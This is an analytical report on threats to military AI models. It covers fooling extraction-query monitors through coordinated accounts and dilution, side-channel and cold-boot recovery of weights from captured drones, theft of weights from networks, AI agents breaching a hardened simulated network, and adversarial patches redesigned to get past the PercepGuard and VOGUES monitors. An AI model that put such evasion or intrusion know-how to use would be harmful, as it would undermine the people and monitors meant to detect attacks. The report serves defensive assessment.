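F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall, but if hardly any of the traffic is malicious, its precision is close to zero, so its F1 is also close to zero.

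| Situation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, accounts judged separately | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| Coordinated accounts, judged separately | none (no correct alarms) | 0% | 0% |
| Coordinated accounts, pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Pooled, attack diluted in ordinary traffic | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

The monitor failed completely in the second case because no account sent enough queries for it to start assessing them. Pooling all the accounts fixed this. The attackers then hid their queries among ordinary ones, at about one in a hundred, and the pooled monitor became useless. It flagged nearly all the traffic, which gave it 99.3 percent recall but only 1 percent precision.

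F1 understates the monitor's usefulness in the first case. The monitor missed more than half of a lone attacker's queries (46 percent recall), but an administrator needs only one correct alarm to suspend the account. In the diluted case, 99 of every 100 alarms are for innocent users, and staff would soon stop reading them.

The experiment was limited to one model that read handwritten digits, with PRADA as the only defence and all accounts simulated. Schwarzer and colleagues report how well the monitor caught the 2,500 malicious queries, but not how good the resulting copies were. The result is best read as a counterexample: a monitor that passes a test against one attacker may fail against a group. Anyone buying a monitor for military use should therefore insist on a test against a group. Schwarzer and colleagues want future monitors to measure how much a set of queries reveals about the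 model, whoever sent them, but they have not yet built one.

### What the defences cost the user

Pooled monitoring makes more sense on a closed military network than on the open web. The simulated attack used 400 accounts. On a commercial service, an attacker can open them under invented names, but on a network that ties each account to a vetted person, the attacker would have to hijack 400 accounts or recruit their owners. Dilution also requires far more traffic. If one query in a hundred is malicious, sending 2,500 malicious queries takes about 250,000 in all. Pooled monitoring causes false alarms and reduces users' privacy, and its logs must be protected from theft because they record what analysts were looking for. Its main weakness is an insider who sends real images from real missions. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitor should not treat data resembling the model's normal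 work as suspicious, or it will flag legitimate users.

Query limits suit only systems that answer few queries in normal use. A daily limit of 500 questions would not affect a staff officer who asks a chatbot 50. But at Maven's pace, a system produces 10,000 answers in ten hours, as many as the attacks above needed for a fair copy. A detector processing video at 30 frames a second labels 10,000 frames in under six minutes, although neighbouring frames are so alike that they are far less useful for training a copy than 10,000 separate pictures. Any limit strict enough to prevent the copying of such systems would also stop their normal work. Zhao and colleagues describe a variation in which the user's computer must solve a puzzle before each answer. A state can easily supply the computing time, but a battle manager may not be able to tolerate the delay.

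Giving coarser answers, such as labels without confidence scores, is easy to do and offers some protection against copying. When Tramèr and colleagues had only labels to work with, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, yet the copies of several kinds of model still matched the originals on more than 99 percent of possible inputs. In one later attack that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate, withholding the scores cut the copy's accuracy from 91 to 79 percent after 20 million queries in each case. Without scores, however, an analyst checking the output cannot look at the doubtful detections first and has to treat all detections alike. Explanations also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, but they are harder to give up because a commander has good reason to want them. The software in the Air Force's DASH wargames usually gave reasons with its rankings. A sensible compromise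 is to show scores and reasons on the screens of people who act on them and to send only labels to everything else.

Some defences falsify answers instead of trimming them. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two that changed about 1 percent of the labels, roughly what they thought a careful user could tolerate, and in most cases the copies lost no more than one percentage point. Another defence answers correctly when an input looks familiar and wrongly when it doesn't, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs come from someone trying to copy the model. This makes it unsuitable for a targeting system, because new enemy vehicles, burnt-out hulks and new terrain also look unfamiliar, and it would give wrong answers to the forces using it when they most needed help.

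A watermark is a secret set of inputs to which the model has learned to give unusual answers. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. This may help a company in court, but as Oliynyk and colleagues say, a watermark provides evidence of theft and does not prevent it. An armed force is unlikely to get the chance to query an enemy's copy, and would have no court to hear its case. Watermarks might still be useful if each contractor or ally received a differently marked version, so that a recovered copy could be traced to the leak. Watermarking has little downside for the user, though Zhao and colleagues warn that a determined thief may be able to remove the mark.

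All of these defences work only while the owner controls the connection between the user and the model. A captured drone or a second-hand landing aid has no user account to suspend, and nobody monitors its log.

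## Evidence on taking models from captured equipment and breached networks

An enemy that captures a drone can try to copy the AI model's weights directly instead of collecting the model's answers. The weights have to be on board because jamming may cut the radio link, and the drone's processor has to read them unencrypted for every frame of video. Encryption protects the file while the drone is switched off, but the drone has to decrypt it without anyone there to type a password, so the captor may get both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it. Armies also expect to lose cheap drones, which gives the enemy plenty of samples, and the low price leaves little money for protecting each one.

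A captor would probably try the easy methods first: copying an unencrypted file from storage, connecting to a port that the manufacturer left open for repairs, or exploiting a software flaw. If those fail, it can measure the chip while the model runs.

### How a chip reveals its weights

A side channel is a physical by-product of computing, such as the power a chip draws or the electromagnetic field around it. Each kind of layer in a neural network produces its own pattern in these signals. An attacker can work out the network's structure, though not its weights, by comparing a recording of the signals with recordings of known layers.

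Recovering the weights takes statistics. The chip multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds the result to a running total s:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

The chip stores the total in binary, and the signal tends to rise with the number of ones, or the number of digits that change. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict this count for every possible weight and see which predictions match the measurements. In this invented example, the total starts at zero and the attacker is choosing among three possible weights.

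| | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones in the total if w = 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ones in the total if w = 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ones in the total if w = 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Measured signal | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The weight is 3. The attacker can now calculate the running total and move on to the next weight. On a real chip, many other operations happen at the same time and their noise obscures the signal, so the attacker may need millions of recordings, called traces.

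### What researchers have recovered

Two studies attacked commercial chips built to run models outside data centres. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) targeted Google's Edge TPU, and *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) targeted two of Nvidia's Jetson boards. Both teams worked at a laboratory bench, where they removed the device's heat sink and held an electromagnetic probe close to the circuits while the device ran.

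| Study | Device | Other access needed | Time | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Running their own models on the same board | About 3 hours per layer | Structure, no weights |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | Known structure and inputs, an identical practice device | 11 to 12 days, then 6 minutes per weight | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | The same | 2 days, then 5 minutes per weight | 316 parameters from one layer |

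At three hours per layer, recovering the architecture would take three and a half days for the smallest network that Kurian and colleagues tested, which has 28 layers, and about a month for the largest, which has 242. Their 99.91 percent accuracy is for recovering settings such as the type and size of each layer. Knowing only a model's architecture is of limited use for deceiving it. In RAND's 2022 experiment, an attacker with that knowledge did little better than one who knew nothing. But the architecture is a starting point for extracting weights, and Horvath and colleagues assumed that their attacker already had it.

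Horvath and colleagues recovered a small fraction of the millions of weights in the network on the Jetson boards. At six minutes per weight, recovering five million would take one computer 57 years, or a thousand computers three weeks. They concluded that they lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a state would have them. They expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones. The network they tested had random weights rather than trained ones.

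Three of the same researchers later joined a team that tested complete, trained networks, and the expectation did not hold. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a standard encryption key, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even simple networks. One reason is that a network discards detail from layer to layer, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less and the attacker has less to compare. Another is rounding. In the 16-bit format the team studied, numbers between 8 and 16 come in steps of about 0.008, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, and the attacker cannot tell the two apart by measuring the total.

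An attacker does not need exact weights to build a surrogate model. Qaiss and colleagues got a working approximation of an eight-layer network with 5,000 traces and of an 11-layer one with 20,000, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. A little noise could multiply the number of traces needed by a hundred, and with realistic noise the first layer alone took more than ten million. The team knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from a device of this kind. *Guess My Weight* (2026), published a month earlier, describes recovering a single weight.

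This makes side channels a weaker threat to drones than the 2023 results suggested. But the 2026 study tested only one family of statistical methods, and a state may have better methods.

### From the bench to a wreck

Neither Kurian's team nor Horvath's used damaged equipment. A crashed drone's computer may not start. If it does, the captor has to replace the camera's video with known images and run the model millions of times. If the drone loads its model only after receiving a code from its ground station, the captor has nothing to measure. But the captor may have months to work and several wrecks to take parts from. If the drone uses a commercial chip, the captor can buy identical ones to practise on.

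Studying a second-hand landing aid is much closer to laboratory work. The device arrives intact, perhaps with its manuals, and the buyer can run it for as long as necessary.

Reading the weights out of memory is probably more likely to yield a complete model than measuring emissions. Kurian and colleagues list a cold-boot attack that recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. Such attacks work because memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and longer when cooled. The attack on the Intel device did not identify the types and settings of the layers. The Edge TPU attack recovers those, but nobody has shown the two attacks working together on one device.

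### Protecting weights on board

Encrypting a drone's storage prevents a captor from reading the model's weights from a removed storage chip. The operator can load the key before take-off into memory that needs power to keep its contents, so if the drone crashes and loses power, it soon holds only an unreadable file. But if it lands with its battery working, the decrypted weights are still in memory.

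Encrypted memory closes much of that gap by decrypting the weights only inside the processor. It works best with a protected processor, which keeps its keys inside the chip and runs only approved software. Together they stop ordinary cold-boot attacks and probes on the wiring, but not side-channel attacks, because the processor still has to calculate with the decrypted weights.

Designers can shield the chip, add noise, shuffle the order of the multiplications, or mask each value by combining it with random numbers. These measures can slow the model or add weight to the drone, and some fail. *Double Strike* (2026) describes how to defeat MACPruning, a published defence that skips some multiplications in each run.

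A drone can also erase its keys when a sensor detects someone opening the case or when the drone has been out of contact for too long. These signs don't always mean capture, because jamming also cuts contact and a hard landing may look like tampering. A sensitive trigger will therefore disable some drones mid-mission, while a less sensitive one will leave some keys for the enemy.

Putting a smaller model on board limits what is lost if a drone is captured. For example, a drone that only has to find vehicles can carry a model that doesn't recognise ships or radars. But capturing that model is still enough for an enemy who wants to hide vehicles. A shallower model is also easier to extract. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces needed to extract a model rose steeply with the number of layers, while the total number of weights had little effect.

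Replacing a model frequently makes a stolen copy only partly out of date, because a new model trained on mostly the same images is likely to share many of its predecessor's weaknesses, as with RAND's spare models. The owner also has to test every replacement before using it.

### Military anti-tamper policy

The Pentagon's Directive 5200.47E, first issued in 2015, covers equipment that may fall into enemy hands. It describes anti-tamper as engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of critical program information, meaning the parts of a weapon that give US forces a technical advantage. A targeting model fits that description well. Anti-tamper is meant to stop others from copying the technology, altering the system or developing countermeasures. The directive applies to exported weapons as well as those the US keeps.

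The office responsible for a weapon has to identify its critical information and plan how to protect it. The Air Force oversees the policy for the whole department. The detailed technical guidance is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how well the protections would resist the attacks above.

Delaying extraction of a model is a more realistic aim than keeping the model secret permanently. If extraction takes six months and the owner switches to a substantially different model after three, the enemy gets a model that is no longer in use. The cost of protected parts is harder to justify on a cheap drone than on a fighter, because the manufacturer pays for them on every aircraft. But the enemy is more likely to capture the drone, and if both aircraft carry the same model, extracting it from the drone also exposes the fighter's.

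### Stealing the file from a network

Breaching the contractor's network avoids all these difficulties. The servers hold the full-precision weights, often with the training images and test results. Copying these files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

Companies that host models for others are also targets. In October 2026 Fireworks AI, an American firm with more than 10,000 customers, reported that hackers had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. The hackers reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Later that month someone broke into an outside provider that housed the firm's servers. A contractor that trains models on rented computers therefore depends on the security of both the hosting company and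 that company's providers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the best-known scale for protection against this kind of theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below.

| Level | Likely to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
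| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that hinders copying |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced network isolation |

According to RAND's 2024 press release, RAND's experts judged that an amateur would have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software of an average technology company with level 1 defences, while a top state would have more than an 80 percent chance. The experts disagreed strongly about side channels, and later experiments have not fully settled that question.

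The scale applies to the largest language models, and part of it does not suit the small models used on drones. RAND assumed that the weights fill terabytes, which makes copying slow and easier to detect. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days, while a detector with five million two-byte weights takes ten seconds. Contractors with small models therefore have to rely more on controlling who can access the file.

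None of RAND's priority measures was in wide use in 2024. A later RAND report applied the same approach to algorithmic know-how, which is harder to contain because it is spread across documents, code and people's heads. In May 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out an initial set of requirements for RAND's highest security level.

The leading companies have not reached level 4. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against state hackers using advanced techniques. The Pentagon has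 used models from both companies. The ratings describe the companies' defences rather than the Pentagon's networks, but a thief who took the weights from a company could study the military's model, or a closely related one, in the white-box setting.

Better security can slow development. Anthropic says it postponed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to the Israeli report *חשש בארה"ב*, published by ynet. The report also notes that there is no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen models from either of the two companies it discusses.

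### AI agents make intrusion cheaper

RAND's levels are based on the assumption that skilled intrusion takes scarce people and money. An experiment published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) weakens that assumption. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted weaknesses. It gave AI agents the single goal of recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator of the research systems. An intruder with that administrator's access could probably copy any weights stored on those systems.

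OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that ran to completion, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra; with GPT-6.2 Astra it cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

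Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them more initial access than AISI intended, though no login. The $168 therefore covers only the work after an attacker has a foothold, not the work of getting in or avoiding a security team.

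The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. The result is therefore less informative about most businesses, but perhaps more informative about a defence contractor that keeps its sensitive work off the cloud. If such a network has no outside connection, an attacker would first need an insider or an infected device to gain access.

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said, citing the head of the National Security Agency, that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all US classified systems within hours. An official told the Associated Press, more cautiously, that the model had identified weaknesses during a test. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports both accounts. They differ on whether Mythos actually got in, which matters a good deal for judging how safe a model is on a classified network.

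State hackers already use AI agents. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool against technology firms and government agencies, with people doing as little as 10 to 20 percent of the work, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025). Anthropic could detect this because the hackers were using its service. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models with freely downloadable weights to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027. A state could run such a model on its own computers, with the safeguards removed and no supplier monitoring its use.

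## Experiments on deceiving cameras, radar and other sensors

An attacker who has a model's weights, whether from a wreck or a hacked server, can calculate which inputs will deceive it. This usually works on digital images. It is much harder with a painted object that a moving aircraft films from a distance, and only some of the experiments have tested this.

### Chosen changes and random ones

Evasion is an optimisation problem. Given an input x and a model f, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that alters the output:

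minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with x + δ in the allowed set

The allowed set contains the changes the attacker can make, such as altering every pixel slightly or repainting only the roof of a lorry. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer sets that answer as the condition. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that attacking a drone's steering model without choosing an outcome might even improve the model's performance.

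Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total passes a threshold. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is too little for a person to notice. To hide a tank, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and lightens every pixel with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

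chosen change: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

Random noise of the same size pushes the score up about as often as down, so most of it cancels out. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

random change: √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

A change chosen by the attacker affects the detector's score 100 times as strongly as random noise of the same size. If a tank scores 0.5 above the threshold, the attacker can hide it by changing each pixel by just over 0.005, while random noise would practically never hide it. Rain, fog and sensor noise can change pixels by much more, but these changes do not depend on the model's weights. Good performance in bad weather therefore does not show that a detector can withstand an attack.

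In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues tested a prototype model from Airbus that sorts pictures taken from a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and none of these. For each of 1,097 images, a program called a verifier tried to prove that no change to the image within a stated limit could alter the model's answer.

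| Allowed change | Images proved safe |
|---|---|
| Whole image lighter or darker by up to 0.5 | 958 (87%) |
| Each pixel separately, by up to 0.05 | 235 (21%) |
| Each pixel separately, by up to 0.1 | 14 (1%) |
| Each pixel separately, by up to 0.15 | 4 (0.4%) |

Changing the brightness of the whole image has little effect because the changes passing through positive and negative weights largely cancel out. Far fewer images were provably safe when each pixel could change separately, even by a tenth as much. Elboher and colleagues call these separate changes "noise" and attribute them partly to the camera's sensor. This could mislead readers, because the proof has to cover every pattern of changes within the limit, including patterns that only an attacker would produce. An image that fails the proof may still be safe from ordinary sensor noise.

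In the simple model, the attacker's advantage over noise is the square root of the number of pixels, so smaller images should help the defender. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a simulated Cessna that steered along a taxiway using images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The advantage is about 11 for an image of that size, compared with 100 for a 10,000-pixel image. A taxiway is still recognisable in such a small image, but a distant tank would not be visible.

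### Why attacks transfer between models

The same arithmetic shows why a surrogate is often enough for an attacker. Suppose the surrogate's weights are the same size as the original's but have the same sign for only 60 percent of the pixels. A change computed on the surrogate pushes the original's score the intended way on those pixels and the wrong way on the other 40 percent, so the score moves by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the full effect, which is still 20 times the effect of noise. The attacker can recover the full effect by changing each pixel five times as much. This need for larger changes may be one reason the minute changes that Oliynyk and colleagues tested rarely transferred.

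Deep networks behave roughly linearly when the changes to their input are small. Models trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on similar features, so they often partly agree. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a review by Radanliev, Santos and Maple, concludes that how well an attack transfers from one model to another depends heavily on how similar their architectures are and how much the data differ. An attacker can also design a pattern against several models at once. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) does this with two detectors because attacks designed on a single model transfer less well.

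### Printed patterns seen from the air

A printed pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, as dust covers part of it and as the vehicle moves. Attackers prepare for this by testing each version of the pattern on many altered pictures during the design, a method called expectation over transformation:

maximise the average of L(t(x + δ)) over many transformations t

L is the model's loss, and each t shrinks, rotates or darkens the picture in a different way. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) credits this method with making attacks robust to changing physical conditions. But a pattern that has to work in all conditions will usually be weaker in any one of them than a pattern made for that condition alone.

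The method also can't restore detail that the camera fails to record. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide that covers 170 metres of ground from a height of 400 feet, a sheet four feet square would take up about 200 pixels, compared with 25,600 in the smaller of RAND's digital patterns. Military vehicles are harder to disguise this way, because a bright pattern that hides a tank from a model may attract an analyst's attention, and camouflage netting would cover the pattern.

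*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on RAND's desert trial, gives a more pessimistic assessment of these attacks than the 100-foot limit in RAND's main study. In digital tests, the patterns succeeded partly because they covered the image. A random pattern cut one detector's score from 45 to 27 percent, and a designed one of the same size cut it to zero. In the 22 desert videos, the researchers found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended. The patterns worked moderately well only in close-up phone photographs.

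Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main cause. One pattern covered a square 48 metres wide in the satellite images used to design it, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. In a digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. Varying the scale during the design did not help. But the team had modest resources and judged some of the results by eye, so the trial shows that the attack is difficult but does not prove it impossible.

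A sheet of about the same size worked better from a lower height. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, an older detector they had adapted to overhead pictures of cars. In digital tests, an adversarial pattern on the car's roof cut the detector's accuracy from 56 to 6 percent, while a random pattern cut it to 20 percent. In outdoor tests, they measured how much of the detector's usual confidence remained.

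| Printed pattern | Camera height | Confidence remaining |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | About 40 m | 20–34% |
| On the roof | About 60 m | 21–75% |
| On the ground around the car | About 40 m | 43–75% |

In digital tests, the patterns on the ground reduced the detector's confidence most, by up to 86 percent. Outdoors, they were less effective than the roof patterns, so digital tests may not even show which of two attacks is better. Designing the patterns to withstand simulated rain and fog did not make them more effective in the digital tests.

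Lower confidence also does not always hide the car. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the detector reports everything above 0.25, it still reports the car. Some of the outdoor effect may come just from covering the roof, as with the random pattern. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites an earlier study, so these flights may be older than the paper.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to, because RAND filmed mostly from two to three times as high as Woo and Lee did. Woo and Lee's results suggest that a printed sheet can still have some effect at 130 to 200 feet, above RAND's 100-foot limit.

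A parked aircraft has more room for a pattern than a car roof. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) describes a method that scales the pattern to the aircraft's size in the image and makes a detector miss the aircraft. In *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense*, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology designed patterns that cause both missed aircraft and false detections, and tested them on a collection of aircraft images. An air base could use the false detections much as it uses decoys.

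### Drones that follow a person

A drone's reaction to an attack on its camera can make the attack stronger. Some drones use a model to draw a box around a person in the camera image, then follow the person by keeping the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used patterns printed on umbrellas to make this box shrink. The drone reacted as if the person were moving away and flew closer, which gave its camera a sharper view of the pattern.

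In the first physical trials, the researchers knew the model's weights. For safety, they carried the drone by hand, moving it forward until the box was back to its original size. They started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, and the drone came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, every time, though some trials started inside that range. Patterns designed to keep working at close range also met a stricter test, bringing the drone within half a metre in every trial with both models they were tried on, while simpler patterns never did.

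Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing the AI models they used. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting from 12 metres, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. Two lighter drones that normally follow from about 2 metres did crash, the DJI Neo in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. The samples are small, so six successes in ten flights are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 percent.

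Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones. On recorded video, patterns tuned for close range scored 54 percent on average against the model they were designed for, but 4 percent against other models. Less specialised patterns scored 34 percent against their own model and 13 percent against others. The score is strict, since reliably halving the drone's distance would earn only about 50 percent. An attacker therefore has to accept a weaker pattern that transfers better between models, unless they can buy the same drone and extract its model.

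In these flights, consumer drones followed people from within about 20 metres. A military drone may follow a vehicle from much farther away, where an umbrella would be too small to matter.

### Cameras for landing

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) at Airbus tested a landing aid in which a neural network finds the four corners of the runway and a geometric formula calculates the aircraft's position from them. On 1,000 unaltered images, half the position errors were below about 200 metres. For each of 100 images, the researchers then searched for the camera roll and contrast that produced the largest error.

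With up to 10 degrees of roll and a moderate change in contrast, two seconds of searching per image raised the median error above 1,000 metres. Less than 2,600 metres from the runway, about 15 degrees of roll was enough to make nine in ten images fail. Farther away it took about 30 degrees, which airliners rarely exceed in normal operations.

These figures overstate the danger in one respect. Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network failed to find the runway, but a landing aid that gives no position is safer than one that gives a false position, because the pilot knows to use something else. The test also treated each image separately, whereas a real system could reject a position that jumps a kilometre between consecutive frames.

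The experiment involved no attacker, since an enemy cannot normally choose an aircraft's roll, but it shows that the result of a robustness test depends on the search method. A standard attack that follows the model's gradient, like the fast gradient sign method but in many steps, got stuck at a median error of about 500 metres and did worse than trying settings at random. A developer who relied on this attack alone would have thought the system much more robust than it was.

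### Radar images and position reports

Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a picture of the ground, in any weather and at night. People find these pictures hard to read, which helps an attacker because users depend more on the AI model and the deception doesn't have to look natural.

The usual tool for deceiving an imaging radar is a corner reflector, a set of metal plates that returns a strong echo. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates reflector positions that should work from many directions. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the AI model, the attack succeeded 69.1 percent of the time in simulation. The researchers modelled the physics in detail but state that nobody had yet physically demonstrated such an attack on an imaging radar.

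Papers from 2026 do not clearly demonstrate a physical attack either. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes an attack that resembles electronic jamming and describes it as having strong potential for physical use. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) deceives models by slightly warping the finished image, which an enemy could do only after breaking into the system that processes it. Radar models are probably less well protected than this lack of demonstrations suggests, because ordinary reflectors are cheap and were effective against a detector in RAND's simulation without adversarial optimisation.

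Air-traffic surveillance data are easier to falsify than radar images. Airliners broadcast their own position through a system called ADS-B, and the messages carry no proof of who sent them. A model can look for false tracks, but the attacker can choose a track that a real aircraft could fly. For example, a false track that drifts from the true one by 5 metres per second looks normal between messages but is 1.5 kilometres off after five minutes. A more reliable check is to calculate where the signal came from by comparing its arrival times at several ground stations, which does not depend on the message's contents.

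### How well the defences hold

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. For each example, the training program first looks for a change that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights w to lower the loss on the changed example:

minimise over w the average of [maximum over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ)]

If the search takes ten steps, adversarial training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) says this is too much for small drones, but that seems mistaken in most cases, since the training happens on the ground and the finished model runs no slower. A more serious limit is that the model learns to resist only the kinds of change used in training. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for models that track a single object.

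Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated radius can alter a model's answer for a given image. For a linear model, the radius is the score's margin above the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the margin is 0.5 and that sum is 100, the radius is 0.005 per pixel.

Deep networks are much harder to certify. Elboher and colleagues' classifier had only about 8,000 units and worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The verifier could spend more than six hours on each question. At a radius of 0.05 per pixel, it could not prove 862 images safe. It found a harmful change for 325 of them and left 537 undecided. Airbus does not intend to use that network in its products and is developing more robust ones.

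Randomised smoothing works on larger networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all noisy copies would get that answer, the guaranteed radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Because the system estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. That covers a change of 0.0058 to every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image. But a pattern that covers 1 percent of the image and changes each of its 100 pixels by 0.5 has a length of 5, far outside the guarantee. Classifying so many copies of every frame would also be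 difficult on a small drone.

Detectors need a separate guarantee against printed patterns. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) presents a detector with provable accuracy against square patches anywhere in the image. The detector also reduced the success of attacks designed to defeat it, though only in a flight simulator. Such proofs cover patches only up to a certain size, so an enemy could print a larger patch that falls outside the guarantee.

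Checking one sensor against another can reveal attacks that the designer didn't foresee. A drone that measured its distance to the person directly would have detected that the shrinking box was wrong. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lacked checks that the Mini 4 Pro has. The survey of small-drone security rates the cost of comparing a camera with lidar as medium and the cost of adversarial training as high. But researchers are working on attacks that fool several kinds of sensor at once. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes objects that combine visual patterns with materials that affect infrared sensors and lidar.

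Many defences work less well once an attacker designs around them. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrellas on recorded video against PercepGuard, a monitor that raises an alarm when a tracked box doesn't move like a pedestrian. It detected the original attack 60.7 percent of the time. The researchers then redesigned the patterns so that the box would move plausibly, and detection fell to 2.8 percent. Against a second monitor, VOGUES, the same approach reduced alarms from 88.8 to 52.4 percent. The redesign generally weakened the attack only slightly. An ordinary umbrella set off VOGUES 66.3 percent of the time, so adjusting it to ignore umbrellas would probably have let the attack through as well.

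In 2019 DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to deal with this cycle of defences and new attacks. GARD aimed to develop a theory of robustness, defences against broad classes of attack and a fair way of testing them. It did not produce a general defence. Its most lasting products are probably its public testing tools, which include a test bed called Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD supported. RAND's researchers used the library to make their desert patterns. DARPA has moved on to SABER, which tests autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

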